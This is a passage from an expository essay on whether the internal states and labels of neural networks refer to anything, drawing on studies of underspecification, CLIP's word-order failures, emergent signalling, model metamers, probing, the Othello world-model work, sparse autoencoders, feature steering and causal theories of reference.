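A tag that accompanies horses really does help a classifier to do well on its training pictures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied differences that make almost no difference to the score. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many networks with nearly the same expected loss

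$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

on data like the training data. Here $P$ is the distribution that the training data came from, and $\ell$ is the penalty for giving the answer $f(X)$ when the recorded answer is $Y$. Which of these networks engineers end up with may then depend on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on distorted pictures and on pictures from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They repeated the tests on 30 copies of a larger model that shared a starting point and differed only in the last phase of training.

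| Test | 50 smaller networks: accuracy (standard deviation) | 30 larger networks: accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Some networks did distinctly better than others on pixelated pictures, and their scores on ordinary pictures didn't predict which ones would. If the distortions had simply made the task harder, all the networks should have got worse by about the same amount. On ObjectNet, the overall scores stayed close together, but two of the smaller networks gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average. Many of these disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, because each network was right only about a quarter of the time.

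The networks also disagreed about 16% of the ordinary pictures. Two networks can both get 76% of the pictures right without getting the same ones right, so an equal score is weaker evidence of a common referent than it looks. If success fixes reference, we have to say whether "success" means the overall score or the particular pictures a network gets right.

If the 50 "dog" labels refer to whatever activates them, they probably have 50 slightly different referents, and the random seed determines which one an engineer gets. On a historical theory, it is hard to see how the labels could have different contents, because they all come from the same pictures and recorded answers, and nothing in training favoured one network's way of handling pixelation over another's. If their contents are the same, then when two networks disagree, either one of them is wrong or the history doesn't settle the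 case.

To choose between these last two possibilities, we would have to know whether the task included such pictures. For medical systems, the task sometimes clearly does include them. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The networks differed more in performance on these pictures than on the standard test. A hospital that buys the new camera still wants the label to mean the disease, which doesn't depend on the camera.

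### The grass is eating the horse

Retrieval can succeed even when a model fails to capture much of a caption's meaning. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave models a picture of a horse eating grass and two captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". One model, BLIP, assigned the second caption a probability of 81%. On about 24,000 such tests, CLIP's accuracy averaged across relations was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

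Models like these can find the right picture for many captions even when the words are out of order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in the captions of a standard retrieval test with 5,000 photographs from COCO. CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 30.1% of the original captions and 20.5% of the shuffled ones. BLIP's figure fell from 63.5% to 50.5%. The researchers describe the losses from such changes as marginal, which understates them, since CLIP lost about a third of its first-place results. But both models still did far better than guessing, which would succeed once in 5,000 attempts. Most of what they needed was evidently in the words themselves. If only one picture in a collection shows a horse, some grass and a zebra, a model can find it from those words without distinguishing which animal is eating.

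The same is true of training. CLIP learned to match each caption with its picture from among the other pictures in the batch, and word order affects the penalty only if some of those pictures would fit the same words in a different order. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) has since put this point mathematically. Under its assumptions about how pictures and captions arise, a text network $g$ can satisfy

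$$g(x_1, \dots, x_k) = g(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(k)})$$

for a caption and a reordering $\pi$ of its words, and still bring the penalty for mismatched pictures and captions down to zero.

CLIP's training history supports a different conclusion from the horse classifier's. The annotators' answers distinguished horses from tagged cars, even though no tagged car came up, but CLIP's penalty barely distinguished a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. The penalty therefore gives us little reason to say that the caption's vector refers to a horse eating grass and detects it badly. The vector more plausibly refers to a scene that includes a horse, grass and eating.

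Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training CLIP further on COCO. They added captions with words swapped, which the model had to learn to reject, and pictures that closely resembled one another. The resulting model, NegCLIP, averaged 80% accuracy across the relations. In another test, models had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it, and the further training raised accuracy on COCO captions from 46% to 86%.

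However, a model can pass many of these tests without using the picture. *SugarCrepe* (2023) compared 17 versions of CLIP with two models that receive only the text, and the text-only models did better on nearly all the existing tests. On the test with scrambled COCO captions, a model that scores captions only on grammar got 74%. A text network could pass such a test by giving odd-sounding captions vectors far from every picture's vector.

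NegCLIP's results for individual relations suggest that it learned something of this kind. For "wearing", accuracy rose from 47% to 99%, but only one order makes sense (people wear shirts), so the model doesn't need the picture to choose it. For "to the left of", where both orders usually make sense, accuracy went from 49% to 50%. For "behind", it fell from 56% to 29%. Left and right account for nearly two thirds of all the test cases, but the 80% average doesn't reflect this because it gives every relation equal weight. For the vector to refer to who is doing what to whom, training would have to include cases in which the order changes the penalty and only the picture shows which order is right.

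A later paper, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), locates the failure in the matching of pictures to captions, not in the vectors of either alone. Something in a caption's vector may then distinguish the two scenes without affecting which picture the engine returns. On the stricter concept of representation, which requires the system to use a state, that difference doesn't represent anything in retrieval.

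Other researchers have studied inference, the stage at which a trained model compares a picture with a caption. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports gains from changing only this stage, so the trained networks must have been capable of more than the usual comparison showed. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) also examines the role of inference.

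### Two agents and a page of noise

In the cases so far, training used at least some human words. In the signalling game David Lewis described in 1969, two players invent their own signals. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated a version of the game in which both players are networks. A sender and a receiver get the same two pictures, which show different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender's input also marks one picture as the target, and the sender sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the pictures in random order and uses the symbol to choose one. If it chooses the target, both networks receive a reward.

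The pictures come from 463 categories, so we might expect the symbols to come to name categories. A second version of the game should make this even more likely, because the receiver sees different pictures of a beaver and a bayonet from the ones the sender sees.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on noise. The agents normally receive a vector for each picture from another network that has already learned to recognise objects. The researchers replaced these vectors with random numbers, which left nothing for a category name to apply to. The agents still did well on a task where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

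| Version used in training | Same pictures | Different pictures of the same kinds | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

This is possible if the symbols compare the two inputs. A symbol might mean, for example, "the target is the one whose third number is larger", which works for any two lists of numbers. In support of this, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within each pair of noise vectors and found that the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases.

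That result alone is weaker evidence for the comparison theory than it looks. If each of 100 symbols named a different type of input, and the sender used them all equally often, swapping the target would also change the symbol 99% of the time. Better evidence is that the researchers saw the same patterns with as few as two symbols. If two symbols each named a type covering half of the inputs, both members of a pair would be of the same type half the time. The receiver would have to guess in those cases, so overall success couldn't exceed 75%.

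In the first version of the game, the reward depended only on whether the receiver chose the right picture. It did not depend on an annotator's word or on recognising a beaver as such. There is therefore little reason to think that a symbol refers to beavers but detects them badly. "Beaver" would be only the researchers' interpretation of the symbol.

The second version, in which the sender and receiver see different pictures, is less clear. The two pairs are linked by the kinds of thing they show, and the agents succeeded 83% of the time. Their symbols must therefore carry some information about kinds, or about things that go with kinds, such as water around beavers. Bouchacourt and Baroni say that these agents too fail to capture conceptual properties "at all", but the agents' success on noise shows only that they can manage without this information. They may still use it when they see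 real pictures. We would need to know which comparisons they make with real pictures, and whether those comparisons still hold when the background changes.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that the noise result shouldn't be so surprising, because an easy way to play is to compute a short code from a picture's low-level content, perhaps even from its pixels. To explore what pushes the messages towards visual meaning, its own game makes the receiver find the target among 128 pictures. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that agents in such studies usually get their vectors from a fixed network trained beforehand, so the results concern how the symbols relate to those vectors and tell us less about how the agents would learn to see.

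### A bear that nobody can recognise

We can also start from a network's internal state and look for other inputs that produce it. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They took a natural image $x_0$, such as a photograph of a bear, and recorded the activity $A(x_0)$ at one stage of a network. Then they started with an image of pure noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the distance

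$$\|A(x) - A(x_0)\|$$

(after normalising it) while leaving the weights alone. They kept the result only if the activity matched much more closely than it does for two random pictures and the network put both images in the same category. In a network that passes information forward from stage to stage, every later stage then responds to the two images in nearly the same way.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually tell what an image showed when the researchers had matched the network's activity at an early stage. They did little better than guessing when the match was at the latest stages, although the network recognised these images as reliably as the originals. An image released with MIT's *Neural network images* includes an example that a network classified as a bear.

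The result held for ten standard vision networks, for networks trained without category labels, and for networks that recognise spoken words. Feather and colleagues also trained some networks on pictures altered slightly to fool them, paired with the correct answers. This made their metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

The network may still be good at finding bears in photographs, where nothing like these images would turn up. Its label needn't refer to "bear or this sort of noise" either, just as people can mistake a good waxwork for a person without their word "person" covering waxworks. To settle what the label refers to, we again need to know what its training depended on. Presumably no annotator would have called the noise a bear, and training the network on the noise labelled as not a bear would have changed its weights. On a historical theory, the response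 can therefore be an error. On a theory based only on present causes, the response is correct, and the label covers countless images in which nobody can see a bear.

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, which generally failed to recognise the late-stage ones too. The images that a network confuses with bears are therefore largely peculiar to that network. If they belonged to the label's extension, as the second verdict holds, there would be a strange consequence. "Bear" labels in two networks would hardly ever refer to the same thing, even if both networks sorted every photograph correctly.

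Metamers are also only a sample of the images a network treats alike, and they may not be typical, since the procedure starts from noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search and found images further from the original that late stages still treated as similar. When the search was run on standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far better than they recognised late-stage metamers. This comparison tested recognition by networks instead of people, but Feather and colleagues had found that networks and people usually agree about which metamers are recognisable.

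*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of a single network remain unrecognisable. However, matching one image to the late stages of several networks at once could produce natural-looking images that people would recognise. We would expect this if the networks' common training gives their labels the same referent and each network makes different errors in detecting it. But networks can also share a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP and two networks trained by other methods all treated photographs of fish as similar because of the people in them. An image matched to all three might therefore show a recognisable angler and no fish.

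## Can examining and altering internal states show what they stand for?

Most of the experiments on shortcuts and mismatched captions changed a network's inputs and observed its outputs. Researchers can also read the network's internal states, or overwrite them and see what the network does next.

### Training a probe

The usual tool for reading a state is a probe. Suppose we want to know whether one stage of an image network encodes the presence of a dog. We run the network on 10,000 pictures, record the vector $h$ that this stage produces for each, and note whether the picture shows a dog. We then use 8,000 of these pairs to fit a small classifier, such as

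$$p(\text{dog} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. This is the mail filter's formula, applied to a network's internal state instead of to word counts. Only $w$ and $b$ change during training, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, we test the probe on the other 2,000 pairs, since it might have memorised the first 8,000. *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out the procedure formally.

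If the probe does well, the state carries information about dogs, but the network may not use it. Suppose a mail filter's vector has an entry for the hour each message was sent, and that entry has a weight of zero after training. A probe could tell night mail from day mail perfectly, even though the hour never affects the score.

A powerful probe may also compute a property from traces of the input that remain in the state, even when the network itself never computes that property. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

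These limits are well known, but researchers don't always respect them when describing their results. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals. In this pilot study, roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, for instance because the wording suggested a causal role when the evidence came from a probe.

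### What were the readers in the scanner doing?

Brain researchers face the same problem. In a typical decoding study, they train a model to predict a vector for a sentence from the brain activity of someone reading it. If the model predicts well, they may conclude that the brain activity contains a "semantic representation". Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, tested this inference with vectors from seven language models built for different tasks, such as translating English into French, judging sentiment, and finding the picture that goes with a caption.

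The brain scans came from an earlier study in which people read 384 sentences. For each person and model, Gauthier and Ivanova fitted a linear map from the scans to the model's vectors for the same sentences. They then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to the vector predicted from the scan, and counted how many ranked above the right one. A perfect map would score 0, and guessing would average about 192.

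The best models scored about 100, and the top four didn't differ significantly. The caption model was not among those four, but every model except the sentiment model did better than chance.

A successful map to a model's vectors does not show that the readers were doing that model's task, such as translating into French or searching for pictures. The models' vectors partly predict one another, so a map to any of them can succeed because of what they share. Gauthier and Ivanova recommend that researchers who claim to have found a representation also specify the task it serves and the mechanisms that produce and use it.

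### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar demands into tests for language models. The framework starts with a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. It then divides the network into the stages that produce an internal state and the later stages that work with it. The states represent a property if they meet three conditions:

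1. Information: they carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, be wrong about whether an input has the property.

A probe tests the first condition. To test the second, Harding proposes removing the information about the property while leaving the state otherwise unchanged. If the system was using the information, its performance should get worse. It is hard to remove only that information. One method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it relies on. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the supposed content from a confounding one. For example, if the nouns in the test sentences were usually longer than the verbs, deleting the "noun" direction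 might also delete information about length.

For the third condition, Harding describes interventions that modify or correct the label that later stages read from a state. In one example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state so that later stages treat "waltzes" as a noun should correct the error.

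*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. It also drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for its purposes.

The third condition, however, is the most important for questions about reference, because it is the only one that mentions error. But the researcher supplies the standard for which outputs count as errors. Suppose we lower the scores of the 150 tiresome newsletters that the mail filter flagged, so that they stay in the inbox.

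| What the label refers to | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited bulk mail | 9,850 | 10,000 |
| Mail that recipients would report | 9,950 | 9,800 |

The same change to the scores corrected 150 misrepresentations on the consent reading and introduced 150 on the complaint reading. johnswentworth and Petersen point out that a theory of representation should explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without relying on a further interpreter. Harding doesn't claim to provide such an explanation. Her tests are meant to be compatible with different theories of content, such as Shea's, which we could use to identify the task.

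### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

An interpretation of a network's internal states can pass such tests and still need replacing, as happened with the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

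In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they removed every game with a certain opening move from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

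They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the network's eight stages. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. To test whether it used this information, they changed a state $x$ until the nonlinear probe reported a different board $B'$, in which one disc had, say, turned from white to black:

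$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's answer $p_\theta(x)$ is from the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is like training a probe, except that the state is adjusted instead of the probe's weights. The researchers repeated the change at later stages, which would otherwise have restored information about the original board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

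The network therefore seemed to represent black and white discs. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they are trained instead to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from those of the opponent ("yours"). Simple vector arithmetic based on this distinction was enough to control the network's moves.

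Suppose a disc stays black for two turns while its neighbour stays white.

| Player to move | Disc | Is it black? | Is it "mine"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black disc | Yes | Yes |
| Black | White disc | No | No |
| White | Black disc | Yes | No |
| White | White disc | No | Yes |

At any one turn, the two ways of describing the discs divide them into the same two groups. If Black is to move, "mine" and "black" apply to the same discs, and if White is to move, "mine" and "white" do. A probe trained only on positions with Black to move would give us no reason to prefer one description to the other. We can tell the descriptions apart by following a disc from one turn to the next, because its colour stays the same but whether it counts as "mine" changes.

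This also explains why the first linear probes did badly. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$m = ct \quad \text{and} \quad c = mt$$

If the network encodes $m$ and $t$, a probe has to multiply them to find the colour, which a linear probe can't do but a nonlinear one can. A linear probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 23.5% of all squares. The trained network's linear probes did only slightly better.

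The first interventions couldn't have revealed the problem. When it is Black's turn, changing a white disc to black is the same as changing "yours" to "mine", so both interpretations predict the same new moves.

Even "mine" isn't quite right, since the network predicts both players' moves and doesn't play for either side. "Belonging to the player about to move" is better, but "black after an even number of moves and white after an odd number" is another candidate. Because Black moves first, the two descriptions agree until a player has no legal move and has to pass, so researchers could compare them on games with passes.

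Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features for it. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't settle whether the features refer to a board or only to properties of the list of moves.

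### Where a feature gets its name

A probe can only look for a property that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for structure in another network's states without being given a property. Its encoder $\phi$ turns a state $a$ into a list of numbers called features, which is usually longer than $a$, and its decoder $\psi$ rebuilds $a$ from that list. Training minimises

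$$\|a - \psi(\phi(a))\|^2 + \lambda\|\phi(a)\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the state. The second penalises the total size of the features, so that most are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each remaining feature will correspond to something a person could recognise.

This formula contains no human words. Researchers label a feature afterwards, by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it most strongly. If these are mostly about dogs, they may call it the dog feature. Often a language model writes the description, and researchers check how well it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues describe this as evidence of correlation, and cite work showing that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

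Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, finds a common weakness in older methods for image networks. One method compared the parts of pictures that activated a neuron with a fixed list of objects. It identified an aeroplane neuron in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. But if the list leaves out what the neuron responds to, the best match on the list will be wrong. The neuron might instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which in these pictures are usually aeroplanes.

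Letting researchers choose their own examples helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they specify a concept with 50 pictures that fall under it and 50 that don't, leaving 1,000 others unclassified. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to classify the rest. Most are absurd, but if the examples are dogs and the counterexamples are teapots, "dog", "pet" and "furry animal" all fit.

Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses, and making artificial pictures in which researchers know every part and texture. This should rule out many candidates, as long as they differ in ways a picture can show.

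The number of features also depends partly on the settings the researcher chooses. An autoencoder might find one feature for dogs or separate features for poodles and terriers. Williams and colleagues question whether any one set of features must be the network's true set. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and different sets of features may likewise suit different purposes.

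That is reasonable if we want to explain or control the network, but it makes misrepresentation harder to define. If a terrier activates the poodle feature, that looks like an error, but activating the coarser dog feature isn't one.

### Turning a feature up or down

To find out whether a feature matters to a network, researchers can add its direction $v$ to a state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. Suppose a feature in a chatbot is active when users ask for help with crimes, and that turning it up makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests, while turning it down makes it comply with harmful ones. This would show that changing the state in this way affects refusals, which no probe could have shown.

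But the feature might stand for "this request is harmful" or for "refuse". If we turn it up while someone is asking for a cake recipe, both interpretations predict that the chatbot will refuse. The first implies that we have given the chatbot a false representation of the request, while the second implies that we have given it an instruction, which can't be false.

To help decide what the feature stands for, we could also ask the chatbot to rate how harmful the request is, without answering it. If turning the feature up raised the rating, that would favour the interpretation "this request is harmful". Other interpretations, such as "this request resembles ones that people called harmful", would still fit.

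Steering may also exaggerate a feature's normal role. Joshi and colleagues warn that $v$ may mix several concepts, that other directions may work equally well, and that the change may affect behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. Inducing refusals also doesn't show that the feature is necessary for them, because the chatbot may have other ways of producing them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers commonly assume a concept is represented by one direction in one layer, and that this direction stays the same across contexts. A concept may have no single representation of this kind.

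### Many explanations of one small network

We could ask for an explanation of the whole network instead of one feature. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards would then leave only one explanation. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. There are several ways to do this:

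- Check that at least one input is 1, and that they aren't both 1.
- Check whether only $a$ is 1 or only $b$ is 1.

Neurons that carry out the first procedure might stand for "at least one" and "both", while those that carry out the second might stand for "only $a$" and "only $b$".

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that produce the right outputs on their own. They found 85 circuits. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

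One neuron can have two interpretations. If it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activity can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron stands for "at least one" if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and for "both" if only 2 does. Either choice is acceptable if the interpretations of later neurons fit with it.

The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map each one onto parts of the network. They required every change to a step in the algorithm to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the neurons. Even so, they found 159 mappings that met this requirement perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

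In further tests with different logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping to an algorithm.

These networks are tiny, and the interpretations allow only two values per variable. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a large model trained on many tasks might be less ambiguous than these results suggest. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the ambiguity, since Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

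In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They even fitted an algorithm to language models with random weights.

For example, if no two pictures produce exactly the same state in an untrained network, a sufficiently complicated mapping could identify the picture from the state, look up whether it shows a dog, and report the answer. The mapping, not the network, would then be recognising dogs. Interventions could succeed in a similar way if every output we might want has a state that produces it, because the mapping can look up that state too.

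### What stricter tests can rule out

An obvious reply is to limit the kind of mapping allowed. Allowing only linear mappings rules out most of these lookup tables. This limit can be useful, as in the Othello network, where the nonlinear probe fitted black and white while the linear one pointed to "mine" and "yours".

However, we need a reason to think that networks encode things linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, but small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use nonlinear codes. Allowing only linear mappings therefore relies on a hypothesis about how networks work, and a successful linear mapping supports a gloss only as far as we trust that hypothesis.

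Under stronger assumptions, it is possible to prove that there is only one set of features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, consider states of the form

$$z = Gc$$

where $c$ lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of the matrix $G$ is a concept's direction. Suppose at most $s$ concepts are present at once, any combination of that many can occur, and any $2s$ columns of $G$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Two different concept lists then can't produce the same state. If they did, their difference would involve at most $2s$ concepts and satisfy $G(c-c')=0$, which the independence of the columns rules out.

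Squires and Ravikumar show that the distribution of states then determines the directions, except for their order and scale. For instance, suppose states are points in a plane. If only one concept is present at a time, the points lie along a few lines, each in the direction of one concept. If two can be present at once, the points may fill the plane and hide the lines.

Sparse autoencoders usually rely on assumptions that leave out some of these conditions, so they don't have the same guarantee. In practice, training one twice on the same data can produce very different features. Even when the guarantee applies, it doesn't supply the glosses. We could know that there are three directions, for example, without knowing which one to call "dog".

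New data can help show what an internal state stands for if the candidate referents vary separately in that data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change in a text's sentiment comes with a change in its topic, no method can recover the two separately from those texts. Positive and negative reviews of the same film would separate them.

Some rival interpretations remain however many tests we run. Northern and southern reedfinches look the same in pictures, so a search engine's states will be the same for both, before and after any intervention. Tests may also leave open whether a system represents the world or people's accounts of it. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems represent only human representations, since they learn from texts and photographs that people made. Interventions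 can show which pattern a model relies on where people's accounts are wrong, as with the proposed test about Australia's capital, but not whether a model that repeats a common mistake is misrepresenting the world or correctly representing what people believe.

The two filters with the same weights, one trained on recipients' answers and the other on consent records, are the clearest case because every intervention has the same effect on both. Anyone who thinks examining a network's insides must settle what its labels refer to therefore has to deny that these two labels refer to different things, which requires an argument against the historical theories.

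## Can a system take over reference from the people who build it, use it or wrote its data?

Those two filters differ only in what people did around them, so perhaps people supply the reference. On the simplest version of this view, all of a filter's content is derived, like a road sign's. Its score means "spam" because the people who run the filter use it that way. If the filter flags a plumber's invoice, it is wrong because its users don't count invoices as spam. A stop sign still means "stop" even when every driver ignores it, so on this view success hardly matters to what a representation refers to.

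Harnad objected that meaning of this kind is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads. Someone who already speaks English might manage to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought a computer that merely manipulates symbols is more like someone who has to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language, with neither of these to draw on. He proposed to ground the computer's elementary symbols in an ability to sort the things its sensors detect, and suggested that neural networks could learn this ability.

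An image search engine has this kind of ability, but the example of the two reedfinch species shows that the ability doesn't settle what the engine's labels refer to. Harnad also assumes that a symbol's referent depends on what its user can do, which many philosophers of language deny.

### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke attacked the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives an example in the same spirit. Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama wasn't born in the United States. If she then repeats this claim or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

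In Kripke's explanation of how names refer, someone first gives a thing a name, as parents name a baby. Other people pick up the name from the parents, and still others from them. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to the person the parents named, even if she can't remember where she heard the name. But each speaker must intend, on learning the name, to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

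A name can therefore keep its referent even when the person using it makes many mistakes. Martha could get every fact about Obama wrong, and her mistakes would still be about him. If AI systems could join such chains, they could refer to things they have never detected and couldn't recognise. But joining a chain requires the intention, which a mail filter presumably can't have.

### What could make a credit score about risk?

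Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, try to remove this obstacle. In their main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network, has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 weighted connections, which doesn't help. Cappelen and Dever think this is like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They look instead at how the network got its weights. Programmers gave it records of past borrowers, compared its outputs with labels such as "high risk" that people had attached to those records, and adjusted the weights to improve the match. With different training data, the same network might have learned to sort people by their politics.

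SmartCredit doesn't meet Kripke's conditions. It never points to a risky borrower and names the property, and it doesn't intend to use "high risk" as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever reply that Kripke described how reference works among humans, and that pointing and intending may be human ways of doing something more general. The difficulty is deciding how much human detail to remove, since removing too little excludes machines for no good reason and removing too much leaves only the claim that content depends somehow on a system's surroundings. They propose that training can take the place of naming. On this view, SmartCredit's output refers to high risk because the programmers scored the network on how well it matched labels for high risk, and the network doesn't need to intend anything.

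Suppose Pat, a programmer, labels thousands of past borrowers and mistakenly gives the label "high risk" to three people who repaid their loans. If the output of a system trained on these labels refers to whatever the people labelled "high risk" have in common, it refers to "high risk, or one of those three". If it refers to what Pat meant to mark, it refers to high risk. The second result is more sensible, but it again depends on an intention, this time Pat's. Going by what the labellers meant would also distinguish the two filters with identical weights, because the people who labelled their training mail meant different things. Going by what the labelled examples have in common couldn't distinguish them, because all the spam in that mail was unsolicited, unwelcome and from the same servers.

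The scoring rule matters too. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk person a probability $L$ of being high risk, two common penalties are

$$\text{Brier: } (1-L)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log-loss: } -\log_{10} L$$

Lowering $L$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the log-loss from 2 to 3. The log-loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many such mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. Suppose the output refers to the simplest property by which the network reliably scores well. That property might be "high risk" with the Brier penalty, but "bitcoin speculator or high-risk person" with the log-loss, because flagging a speculator who is a good risk would then be correct.

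To choose between such theories, Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's principle that we should interpret people so as to give them as much *knowledge* as possible, rather than as many true beliefs. For example, Alex thinks he can judge character from faces. He looks at Bea and says that she has three traits. Bea has none of them, but a stranger in New Zealand happens to have all three. On Williamson's principle, "she" refers to Bea, because Alex knows from seeing her that she is in front of him, and he knows nothing about the stranger. If we maximised his true beliefs instead, "she" would refer to the stranger. For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever would maximise the knowledge of the *interpreter*, because people use these systems to find things out.

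Suppose SmartCredit flags every speculator who applies and 200 other people. Half of the speculators really are high risk, as are 190 of the others.

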